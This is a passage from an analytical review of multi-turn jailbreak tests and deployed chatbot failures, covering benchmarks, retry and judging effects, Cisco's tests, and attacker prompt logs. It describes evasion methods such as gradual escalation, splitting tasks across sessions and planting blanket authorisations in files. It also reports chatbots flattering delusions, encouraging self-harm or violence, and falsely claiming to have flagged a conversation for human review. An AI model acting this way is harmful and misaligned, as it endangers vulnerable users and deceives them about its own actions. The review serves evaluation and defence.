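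Every extra turn is another chance to fail, so these figures don't show that the companions became less safe as they talked. In the seven-turn dialogues, 40% of the failures began in the second or third turn and 16% in the sixth or seventh. Among dialogues that had not yet failed, the chance of failure was roughly 6% per turn in the second and third turns and 3% in the last two. The lower rate in later turns doesn't show that the companions became safer either, because the most vulnerable models and settings probably failed early.

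Many of the behaviours Liao and colleagues tested are also specific to relationships. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.8% of dialogues overall but in 27% of those about infidelity, which has little to do with declining dangerous requests. Because every model had a companion role throughout, the test can't separate the effect of the role from that of the user's persistence.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations (2026)* tested the companion service Character.AI with nine simulated users and classed 35.7% of its replies as harmful. This overall rate doesn't show whether the replies got worse over time, and any filters in the product may have affected the rate.

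## What multi-turn tests measure

The success rate in a multi-turn jailbreak test depends on the test's design as well as the model. Testers decide who writes the user's messages, how many times the attacker may try, who judges the replies, and whether to count replies, conversations or goals. Published rates for the same model can differ severalfold because of these choices.

### Conversations written in advance

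The best-known early collection is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. People wrote the user's side of these conversations. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) count 537 MHJ conversations of 2 to 34 turns each, covering 406 distinct harmful aims.

Replaying a fixed collection of multi-turn prompts makes models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions, but the questions can't be adapted to a model's answers. If the third question is which of "those three" had no alibi, and the model hasn't named three people, the question makes no sense. The attempt then fails, although a person who could rephrase the question might have succeeded. Developers can also train their models on a collection once it is public.

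A test with many conversations can still be narrow. RedQueen, another collection from 2024, combines 1,400 harmful aims with 40 templates to produce 56,000 dialogues. After removing near-duplicates, Song and colleagues found only 656 distinct aims. A model that resists one of these templates will probably resist it hundreds of times, so the 56,000 results carry much less information than 56,000 independent tests would.

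MultiBreak is bigger and more varied, with 10,389 conversations of two to six turns and 2,665 distinct aims. Language models wrote the user's messages. Over several rounds, the researchers tried the conversations on a group of target models, kept the ones that worked and used them to train the writing models further. In one run against Qwen2.5, the success rate rose every round and passed 50% within five rounds.

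The finished collection's success rate on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 54.0% higher than that of the next-best older collection, MHJ. On GPT-4.1 mini, it was 34.6% higher than the runner-up's. Models that looked well protected against some kinds of harm in single-turn tests were much less protected over several turns. An overall average would hide this difference.

However, much of that success rate comes from selection. The researchers kept conversations that had already worked on other models. Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini, which helped select those conversations, also judged the final test. If a judge mistakes some harmless replies for harmful ones, the selection favours conversations that produce such replies, and the final test counts the same mistakes as successes. The collection is useful for finding weak spots and comparing models, but its success rates don't measure how often a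 typical hostile conversation works.

The choice of conversations affects the measured success rate even without this kind of selection. Before the training rounds began, the researchers' starting collection succeeded 10.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. With the same model and judge, RedQueen succeeded about 7.0% of the time and a collection called CoSafe about 6.3%.

### How retries add up

Song and colleagues report the share of conversations that succeed within 1, 5 and 10 tries. The repeats matter because a conversation that fails once may work the next time by chance. If every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

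$$P_N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1$ and ten attempts, this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A model that resists nine attempts out of ten would therefore fail on about two-thirds of the goals. With 50 attempts, it would fail on more than 99%.

The calculation assumes that all goals are equally hard, which gives the highest possible result for a given average. If half of the goals instead have a 20% chance per attempt and the other half never work, the average on a single attempt is still 10%, but the attacker succeeds on only 45% of the goals after ten attempts. If one goal in ten always works and the rest never do, the rate stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. A single-attempt rate of 10% is therefore compatible with a ten-attempt rate anywhere from 10% to 65%, and we can only learn the actual figure from a test that reports both rates.

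The relevant figure depends on the threat. For a determined attacker who needs one good answer, the success rate after many attempts is closer to the real risk. But in these tests a judge identifies the successful answer, while an attacker with ten conflicting answers about a dangerous procedure may not know which one is right.

### The effect of a smaller budget

Zhang and colleagues designed MT-JailBench (May 2026) to find out how much of an attack's reported success comes from the test conditions. They ran five published multi-turn methods (Crescendo, CoA, ActorBreaker, FITD and XTeaming) on the same 159 harmful goals. The attacker could see only the target's replies, not its weights, hidden states or system message.

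They first ran each method as its inventors had set it up, with up to 50 interactions per goal. An interaction is one message to the target and its reply, so retrying a failed message uses another interaction. They then limited every method to 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts after a failure.

They also varied the judging. Each method normally uses its own judge to determine whether an attack has succeeded. In the stricter version, three judging models all had to agree that it had. The table gives the attack success rates on GPT-5 in per cent.

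| Method | Own judge, up to 50 interactions | Own judge, up to 10 | All three judges, up to 50 | All three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

The smaller budget cut CoA's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% and ActorBreaker's by more than half. Both methods rely on going back or starting again when a conversation isn't working. Crescendo's rate hardly changed. On GPT-4o it rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, but this is probably chance, since fewer tries can't really help an attacker and a rate near 75% on 159 goals has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

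If every interaction were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, as the retry formula assumes, CoA's success rate of 45.9% after 10 interactions would rise to about 95% after 50. It reached 81.1%. We would expect this shortfall if some goals are much harder than others, but the comparison is rough because messages in a conversation build on each other and the 10-interaction budget also ruled out restarts.

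In another experiment that supports this, the researchers ran complete attacks up to 15 times, dropping each goal once an attack had achieved it. With Crescendo's way of writing messages, the success rate was high after the first few runs. XTeaming, which uses a different plan for each run, improved more gradually and ended at about the same level. Some goals were still not achieved after 15 runs. An attacker therefore gains a lot from the first few retries and less from later ones, and trying many different plans may work no better than repeating one plan with random changes in wording.

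### The effect of the judge

The judging rule mattered even more than the budget for some methods. On the same GPT-4o conversations, FITD's success rate was 86.8% according to its own judge and 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

Judges disagree partly because many replies fall between refusal and compliance. Suppose the bookshop's assistant declines to name the culprit but adds that only one guest had no alibi. One judge might count this as a refusal because the assistant never gave the name, while another might count it as a successful attack because any reader could work it out. Such replies are common in multi-turn attacks. A model may refuse the last request after giving away most of the answer in earlier turns, or it may answer only part of the request.

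Two of the three judges give a yes-or-no verdict. The third rates harmfulness on a five-point scale and consistently counted fewer successes. The two yes-or-no judges mostly gave similar rates, but the judge from CoA counted fewer than half as many FITD successes as FITD's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed alongside an attack may be too well fitted to it, which inflates the reported rate.

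Requiring all three judges to agree reduces false alarms, but it also misses some real successes. Suppose a model gives the forbidden answer on 20 goals out of 100, and each judge correctly accepts 90% of these answers and wrongly accepts 20% of the other 80 replies. A single judge then reports $18 + 16 = 34$ successes, which is too many. If the judges make their mistakes independently, all three agree on about $14.6 + 0.6$, or 15, which is too few. In practice, the judges tend to make the same mistakes because all three are language models, and their agreement doesn't establish that an expert would find the answer usable.

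The judge also affects the conversation, because an attack stops when its own judge marks a reply as successful. If that judge is lenient, the attack may stop at a reply that the other two judges reject. With a stricter judge, the same method would have continued and might have obtained a more harmful reply. So FITD's 17.6% is a fair count of the harmful replies it collected, but probably an underestimate of what it could do with a better judge.

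### What remains after both controls

With the smaller budget and all three judges, XTeaming has the best result on GPT-5, at 25.2% (40 of the 159 goals). CoA, which had looked the strongest at 81.1%, drops to 11.3%. Crescendo rises from last place to second, swapping places with FITD.

The new ranking is also fairly uncertain. XTeaming's lead over Crescendo on GPT-5 is about 11 goals, which could easily be chance, and Crescendo came first on the other three models. The difference between target models is clearer. Under the strict conditions, all five methods did worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, where Crescendo still reached 67.3%. These tests seem more reliable for comparing models under one set of rules than for measuring how vulnerable any of them is in absolute terms.

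Zhang and colleagues then combined parts of Crescendo and XTeaming into a sixth method, CrescendoX, and ran all three on 21 models. They controlled the budget but used only the five-point judge. The table gives success rates in per cent for eight of the models.

| Model | Crescendo | XTeaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 53.5 | 86.2 |
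| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9 | 40.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5 | 39.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5 | 25.2 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 18.2 |

The combined method did best on 19 of the 21 models, all but the two Claude models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded ten times as often as XTeaming, whose 3.1% success rate would have made the model look almost immune to a tester who used nothing else. A low success rate for one method is therefore weak evidence about other methods, and low rates for several methods are still evidence only about those.

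The researchers point out that the figures for closed models also reflect any filters their companies had in place. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o may therefore not come entirely from refusal training.

### Cisco's tests

Cisco, the networking company, has published some of the most widely quoted multi-turn figures. Its *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight models with downloadable weights, using part of AI Defense, a security product Cisco sells, called AI Validation. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 25.86% on Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% on Mistral Large 2, two to ten times the single-turn rates. Gemma was by far the smallest of the eight models, so its low rate may reflect limited ability as much as reliable refusal.

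*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reported a similar test of 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the researchers ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows success rates in per cent for nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
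| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

GPT-5.4 ranked close to Claude Opus 4.5 on single-turn attack success rate, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Someone choosing a model by its single-turn rate would have rejected Nova 2 Lite, even though it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. Conley and Chang reasonably conclude that developers should publish both rates.

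The two tests differ in more than the number of turns, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. Amazon's three Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test, which extra turns alone can't explain, because an attacker with several turns could always start by sending the single-turn prompt. The single-turn prompts already contained manipulations such as impersonation and careful paraphrase, which Cisco's team had selected partly because they tended to work. The tests also used different content categories. The worst single-turn results were for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, whereas the multi-turn test had categories such as murder, forest exploitation and branded content. Conley and Chang describe their comparison as not causal.

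Ratios can also exaggerate the difference when the starting rate is close to zero, because even a small increase produces a large ratio. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, an increase of 22 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose fourfold, an increase of 55 points.

Cisco also used a different unit from MT-JailBench. It counted attacks, which averaged about 4.8 per conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 11.2% could mean that the successes were concentrated in about 11% of the conversations. If each success was in a different conversation, and Claude faced the average number of attacks in each, about 54% of the conversations would contain a success. CrescendoX succeeded on 24.5% of goals with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so comparing that rate with Cisco's 11.2% doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is twice as safe.

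Some of the smaller differences between models are also within the margin of error. Six models, four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 11.2% and 13.5%. With roughly 466 attacks per model, a rate of 12% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, or more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

The large differences are harder to dismiss. Switching on reasoning cut the multi-turn rate of Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5% in the same test. This is only one model, but the comparison is unusually clean and agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning helped models refuse harmful requests hidden in long documents. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money may not realise that this also affects refusals.

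The researchers grouped the attacks into five strategies. The average success rate ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role-play, but within each strategy the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was 80 to 89 percentage points. Success rates varied far more by model than by strategy, at least among the attacks Cisco used.

The overall success rate also depends on what the test counts as harm. Across all the models, 61.3% of 75 attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 3.7% of 54 attacks about bomb threats. But the test also included attempts to get branded content (48.0% succeeded) and to make a model reveal its instructions (41.3%). These may break a developer's rules, but they are much less serious than help with a weapon, and an overall rate counts them together. The study also took its success labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and it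 refers to the company's wider methodology for the mix of human and automated judging.

Cisco has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the findings are meant to inform Cisco's AI Defense product, and quotes the researchers as arguing that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", which is where that product operates. The figures may still be right, and their broad pattern is similar to MT-JailBench's, where Gemini 3 Pro was also far more vulnerable than the Claude models. But Cisco's interest is a reason to look for independent tests before relying on the exact rates or the recommended remedy.

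### The biological-weapons test of July 2026

In July 2026, The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation (*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

Attack success rates also "hit 88%", according to the headline, but that figure probably comes from Cisco's general test from May rather than the biology test. The article gives a range of 8% to 88% across 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and the number of models, the companies and the results all match the general test. In that test, the 88% was for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, which was not among the three chatbots named in the biology test.

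Without that figure, the report shows that such answers were possible, but not how often they occurred. A successful conversation took five turns, but it could have followed one attempt or a hundred. The report also doesn't say how useful the information was. The Next Web mentions experts who judged some answers about poisons and biological weapons dangerously accurate, but they were reviewing real users' conversations with ChatGPT, not Cisco's test.

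Information "about biological weapons" can be anything from the history of a treaty to a working procedure. A strict test would need an expert to judge whether an answer gives someone real help beyond what a library would. Expert review is slow and expensive, and no general judging model can do this reliably.

### What the extra turns contribute

Some multi-turn jailbreaks work about as well when a tester merges the whole conversation into a single prompt. This is better seen as evidence about what multi-turn tests measure than as a sign that they are unnecessary.

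A multi-turn attack succeeds only if some text makes the model answer and the attacker finds that text. Taking turns helps with the search, because each reply shows what the model will accept and supplies material for the next message. Merging the finished conversation into one prompt keeps the text but removes the search. If the merged prompt still works, the model is vulnerable to that context even without separate turns, and the turns only helped the attacker find it.

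MT-JailBench offers some support for this account. When the researchers swapped individual parts of the attacks, changing the part that writes the messages made the biggest difference. The two methods that did best under strict conditions, Crescendo and XTeaming, write each message after reading the model's previous replies. The other three plan their messages in advance and adjust them only when something goes wrong. The researchers suggest that the first two do better because they make more use of the model's replies.

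If this is right, a low single-turn compliance rate applies to a narrower range of prompts than it seems to. GPT-5.4 complied with 2.7% of the prompts in Cisco's single-turn collection, but its rate might be much higher on other single prompts that are long and contain a whole conversation. Few people would think to write such a prompt from scratch, but they could produce the same text by chatting.

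More attempts don't fully explain the success of multi-turn attacks, because repeating a refused request helped far less than escalation in the length-controlled experiments. Multi-turn tests would be more useful if they routinely included two controls. One would make the same number of fresh single-turn attempts at each goal, to measure how much of the success comes from trying repeatedly. The other would merge the successful conversations into one prompt, to measure how much depends on the turns themselves.

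### Newer models

The models in the May 2026 tests are no longer the latest. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in Cisco's test were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and MT-JailBench used older ones from both companies. For later models, most of the evidence comes from the developers.

Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 found that the model's behaviour over several turns was in line with that of Claude Opus 4.8, with some differences in quality. In conversations about harm reduction, where a user wants to make a risky activity less dangerous, Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed replies than Anthropic considers desirable. A success rate alone could miss this, because both models might pass even if one gives away more than it should. Anthropic also introduced multi-turn tests on election integrity that identify borderline replies as well as failures, and Opus 5 had fewer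 of both than Opus 4.8.

The safety instructions in claude.ai's system message improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, as they did for Mythos 5.1. An outside test that omits these instructions therefore understates the protection in claude.ai.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external attempts to break the model. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

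GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests is measured per request, so the retry formula applies. If each request were an independent attempt at the same goal, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% of the time against Astra. The true figure for Astra is probably lower, because its remaining failures are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of attack. Concentrated failures would also be easier for OpenAI to find and fix than failures spread across every kind of request.

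Developers' tests, like everyone else's, cover only the attacks someone thought to include. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caution concerns whether the model behaves well of its own accord, but it also applies to jailbreaks. CrescendoX used only parts of two published methods, yet its success rate on several models was more than 20 points higher than Crescendo's.

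## Failures in deployed chatbots

Many of the best-known failures of chatbots in everyday use involved people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months, often in distress, and who wanted its help or company. Unlike jailbreak testers, these people were not trying to make the model fail.

These cases often combine failed refusals with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users whether or not they are right. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to self-harm, it has given a reply that its developers trained it not to give. Sycophancy may also do serious harm when the user requests nothing forbidden, for example when a chatbot tells a user that a worthless theory is a breakthrough.

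### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025 in response to what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and direct people to help. Classifiers also blocked replies that went against this training.

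OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that violates its safeguards. Such an answer would be a failed refusal, much like those in multi-turn tests, but without the user attempting a jailbreak.

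The statement gives no figures for this decline and doesn't identify a mechanism. Since the model's weights don't change during a chat, the decline must come from the growing context or from chance. The model's own earlier replies, the weakening influence of the system message, or persona drift could each produce OpenAI's example.

Long conversations could also produce more failures simply because they give the model more chances to fail, even if it is no more likely to fail in the last turn than in the first. The word "degrade" implies that the chance of failure per reply rises, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures that would show this.

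OpenAI also described two problems that have little to do with conversation length. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block it. And if a user felt invincible after two nights without sleep and believed they could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might respond with curiosity, which could reinforce the belief. That user isn't asking for anything forbidden, so the second problem is closer to sycophancy than to failed refusal.

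*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI companies handle suicide-related risks, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly reported difficulty keeping a model safe over a whole conversation. It attributes some of the failures to users who gradually persuade a model to bypass its rules. In OpenAI's example, the failure can happen without the user trying to do this.

### Later figures from OpenAI

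In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Its rate of acceptable replies had risen from 77% to 91% in suicide-related conversations and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependence. A critique published by Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and had warned that future measurements might not be comparable.

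OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It didn't give the starting rates, so the figures are hard to compare. If the 50% is a relative increase, the rate of safe replies could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, but it can't have started above 67%. If it means 50 percentage points, the rate can't have started above 50%.

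On either reading, the earlier system gave the intended reply in at most two-thirds of these cases. That is hard to reconcile with the 95% from October unless the new test was much harder, and OpenAI did design it around challenging cases. Together, the results suggest that measured reliability in long conversations depends heavily on which conversations the tester chooses.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI described a long conversation history making the model's answers worse. The May 2026 update addressed a different fault, in which the model overlooked relevant history, for example by treating a request as ordinary although the user had shown signs of distress much earlier. This second fault is more like the one in the experiments where models failed to recognise a harmful request that researchers had scattered through a long document.

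Warning signs can also disappear when a user starts a new chat, which leaves ChatGPT with too little context rather than too much. OpenAI therefore had a separate model write short notes about earlier safety concerns, which ChatGPT can read in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, though OpenAI again did not give the starting rates.

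All of these results are internal. Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who cautions that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks had no history of mental illness and spent about 300 hours in the conversation. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

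Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly to ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that they flagged more than 85% of the messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the tools to detect the problem but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

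The classifier results are strong evidence of sycophancy but not of failed refusal, since agreeing with a bad theory is not the same as answering a forbidden request. They also don't show that ChatGPT became more sycophantic over time, because a model that agreed 85% of the time from the first day would produce the same total. Daily rates would show whether it did. It would also help to know how often the same classifiers flag ordinary, friendly chats.

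When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter, and a few hours later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that a person would review the case. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't trigger a human review and couldn't see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who at first sent him advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

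The model's earlier answers may have shaped the invented report. Once the transcript contained a claim that ChatGPT had filed a report, a status update was a natural continuation. But Brooks had asked for the update, and a model might invent one in a new chat too. A researcher could test this by removing the first false claim from the transcript and asking the same question again.

Brooks stopped believing the delusion with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini's context contained only what Brooks chose to give it, which fits the idea that the long history kept ChatGPT in the same pattern. But Gemini is also a different model, so its answer might have differed even with the full transcript. A new ChatGPT conversation would have been a better comparison.

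### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages and detected signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' replies. In 37.5% of replies, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

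These logs also show failures of safety training. The researchers checked by hand every message that the language model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. In replies to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged such acts or referred the user to help 56.4% of the time, but encouraged or assisted them 9.9% of the time. In replies to 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3%. One passage of the paper instead gives 17% for encouragement, which may be the discouragement figure used by mistake.

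Refusal training should prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm or violence, so these figures are better evidence of failed refusals than anything in the Brooks case. But they don't show what caused the failures. Too few replies encouraged self-harm to tell whether such replies became more common as conversations went on.

Safeguards can also activate late. Nolan recounts the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective and bipolar disorders who told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned violence. The first replies appeared to encourage his anger. The safety filters activated only afterwards, and ChatGPT then urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day. In OpenAI's hotline example, by contrast, the safe reply came first.

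Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns. They also found that after a romantic message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. If romance keeps people talking, long conversations will contain more of it even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. Johnson and Huo, who appear to have used the same collection of chats, found almost no association between a conversation's length and undesirable content.

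Since these 19 people came forward because of harm, the percentages don't describe typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a better idea of how common serious problems are. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, replace their judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though the rate was higher when users discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some severe cases the chatbot was again sycophantic, emphatically praising users' grandiose identities or agreeing that others were persecuting them.

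*Lost in Delusion* (2026) scores models separately for confirming a delusion, enabling harm and intervening to protect the user. In one of its dialogues, a user getting help with a security test insists that Claude Haiku 4.5 is conscious and describes neglecting sleep and food. The model rejects the claim, calls the neglect a warning sign and continues to help with the test. It neither confirms the delusion nor enables harm, but the paper criticises its replies for lacking warmth.

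### The court cases

Several people and US states have sued OpenAI over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT. What follows are allegations, not findings by a court.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. They also allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to keep people using the product.

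On the same day, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits in San Francisco for private individuals. They had already filed a dozen others, many of which California's courts have combined into one coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's allegation that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Salmani and Lewis cite a wrongful-death suit over an adolescent who died by suicide after reportedly forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months.

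The suits allege both kinds of failure. The California man alleges that the chatbot encouraged a suicide attempt, which would be a failed refusal, and deepened a delusion, which would be sycophancy. Long attachments are consistent with the mechanisms that weaken refusal over a conversation, but a complaint isn't meant to distinguish between those mechanisms, since it presents evidence selected to support one side.

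The verdicts may also leave open whether long conversations made ChatGPT less safe, because the states could win by proving only that OpenAI exaggerated its product's safety. Complete transcripts would be more informative, particularly if they included similar messages from the same user early and late in a conversation.

### A pilot study with 27 conversations

Researchers can also simulate vulnerable users, though these studies are still small. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to compare models' replies through the API with their replies in the chat products people use. Most tests use only the API, so they may miss the effect of a product's own instructions and filters.

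Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented an even smaller study, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, at the ICML conference in 2026. They created nine simulated users and ran each through three 12-turn conversations, 27 in all. They compared three policies: giving the model periodic prompts to ground the conversation in reality, giving it a safety-minded persona once, and not intervening. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the model had confirmed unsupported beliefs.

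Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73, $p = 0.0078$). With nine pairs of conversations, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations of positive and negative differences, so the smallest $p$ this test could give is $2/512$, or about 0.004. The observed $p$ is close to that minimum. But the nine users were invented, and people in a real crisis may behave quite differently.

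The study found no clear difference between periodic grounding and the one-time persona. The estimated difference was −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so either policy could be slightly better.

The judges might also have recognised the policies. The researchers hid the intervention prompts from them, but a simple classifier still identified the policy from the model's replies in 15 of the 27 conversations, compared with nine expected by chance. If the judges preferred the style of the grounded replies, that preference could account for some of the 0.55 points.

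The study gives each conversation a single score, so despite its title, it can't show whether a model got worse between the first turn and the twelfth. Twenty-seven conversations are also far too few to measure rare failures. If a serious failure occurs in one conversation in a thousand, there is only about a 3% chance that a sample this small includes one. The scores measure agreement with false beliefs, so the study is about sycophancy rather than refusal.

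### Attackers' prompt logs

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that criminals and other suspicious users had left on their machines. The logs came from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found that the safeguards "did not provide much protection" and that the attackers hadn't needed sophisticated techniques.

Attackers often claimed to own the systems they were targeting. Others described the work as a security competition or as a search for bugs that a company would pay them to report. Some split a project across several sessions and files so that each part looked harmless. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that some also saved a blanket authorisation in files that the model would read in every new session.

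Splitting a task across sessions differs from gradual escalation within one conversation. If each session starts with an empty history, the model's earlier answers can't make it more willing to comply, but each session may contain too little of the project to reveal the harm. The logs show this kind of concealment, but not whether the models would have refused if given the whole plan.

In one case of failed refusal, an operator wanted to send bulk email to people who had probably never signed up for the service, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users. The model reversed its view, wrote that "the ethical question evaporates" and made up an explanation for data that contradicted the claim.

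The model had clearly recognised the problem, since it had already described it. The claim of a prior relationship seems to have made the request look legitimate, which is one possible reason role framing works. Sycophancy probably contributed too, because the model accepted the claim and also invented an argument for it. The model had also been doing most of the project's engineering, and this cooperation may have made it easier to persuade. Only testing the same claim in a fresh conversation could show whether the cooperation had this effect.

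In another case, the model's resistance increased as the conversation went on, which doesn't fit the idea that refusal steadily weakens. An inexperienced operator asked for a tool to test a home network by flooding it with traffic. The model objected more strongly as it became clear that the operator controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then it had already supplied the basic tool.

The logs can't show how often safeguards fail, because they come from people who kept using the tools and left records. Anyone who gave up after the first refusal would probably have left far fewer records. Talos also found an attacker who responded to a refusal by switching to a model without safeguards, which completed the task.

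### A spying campaign that used Claude

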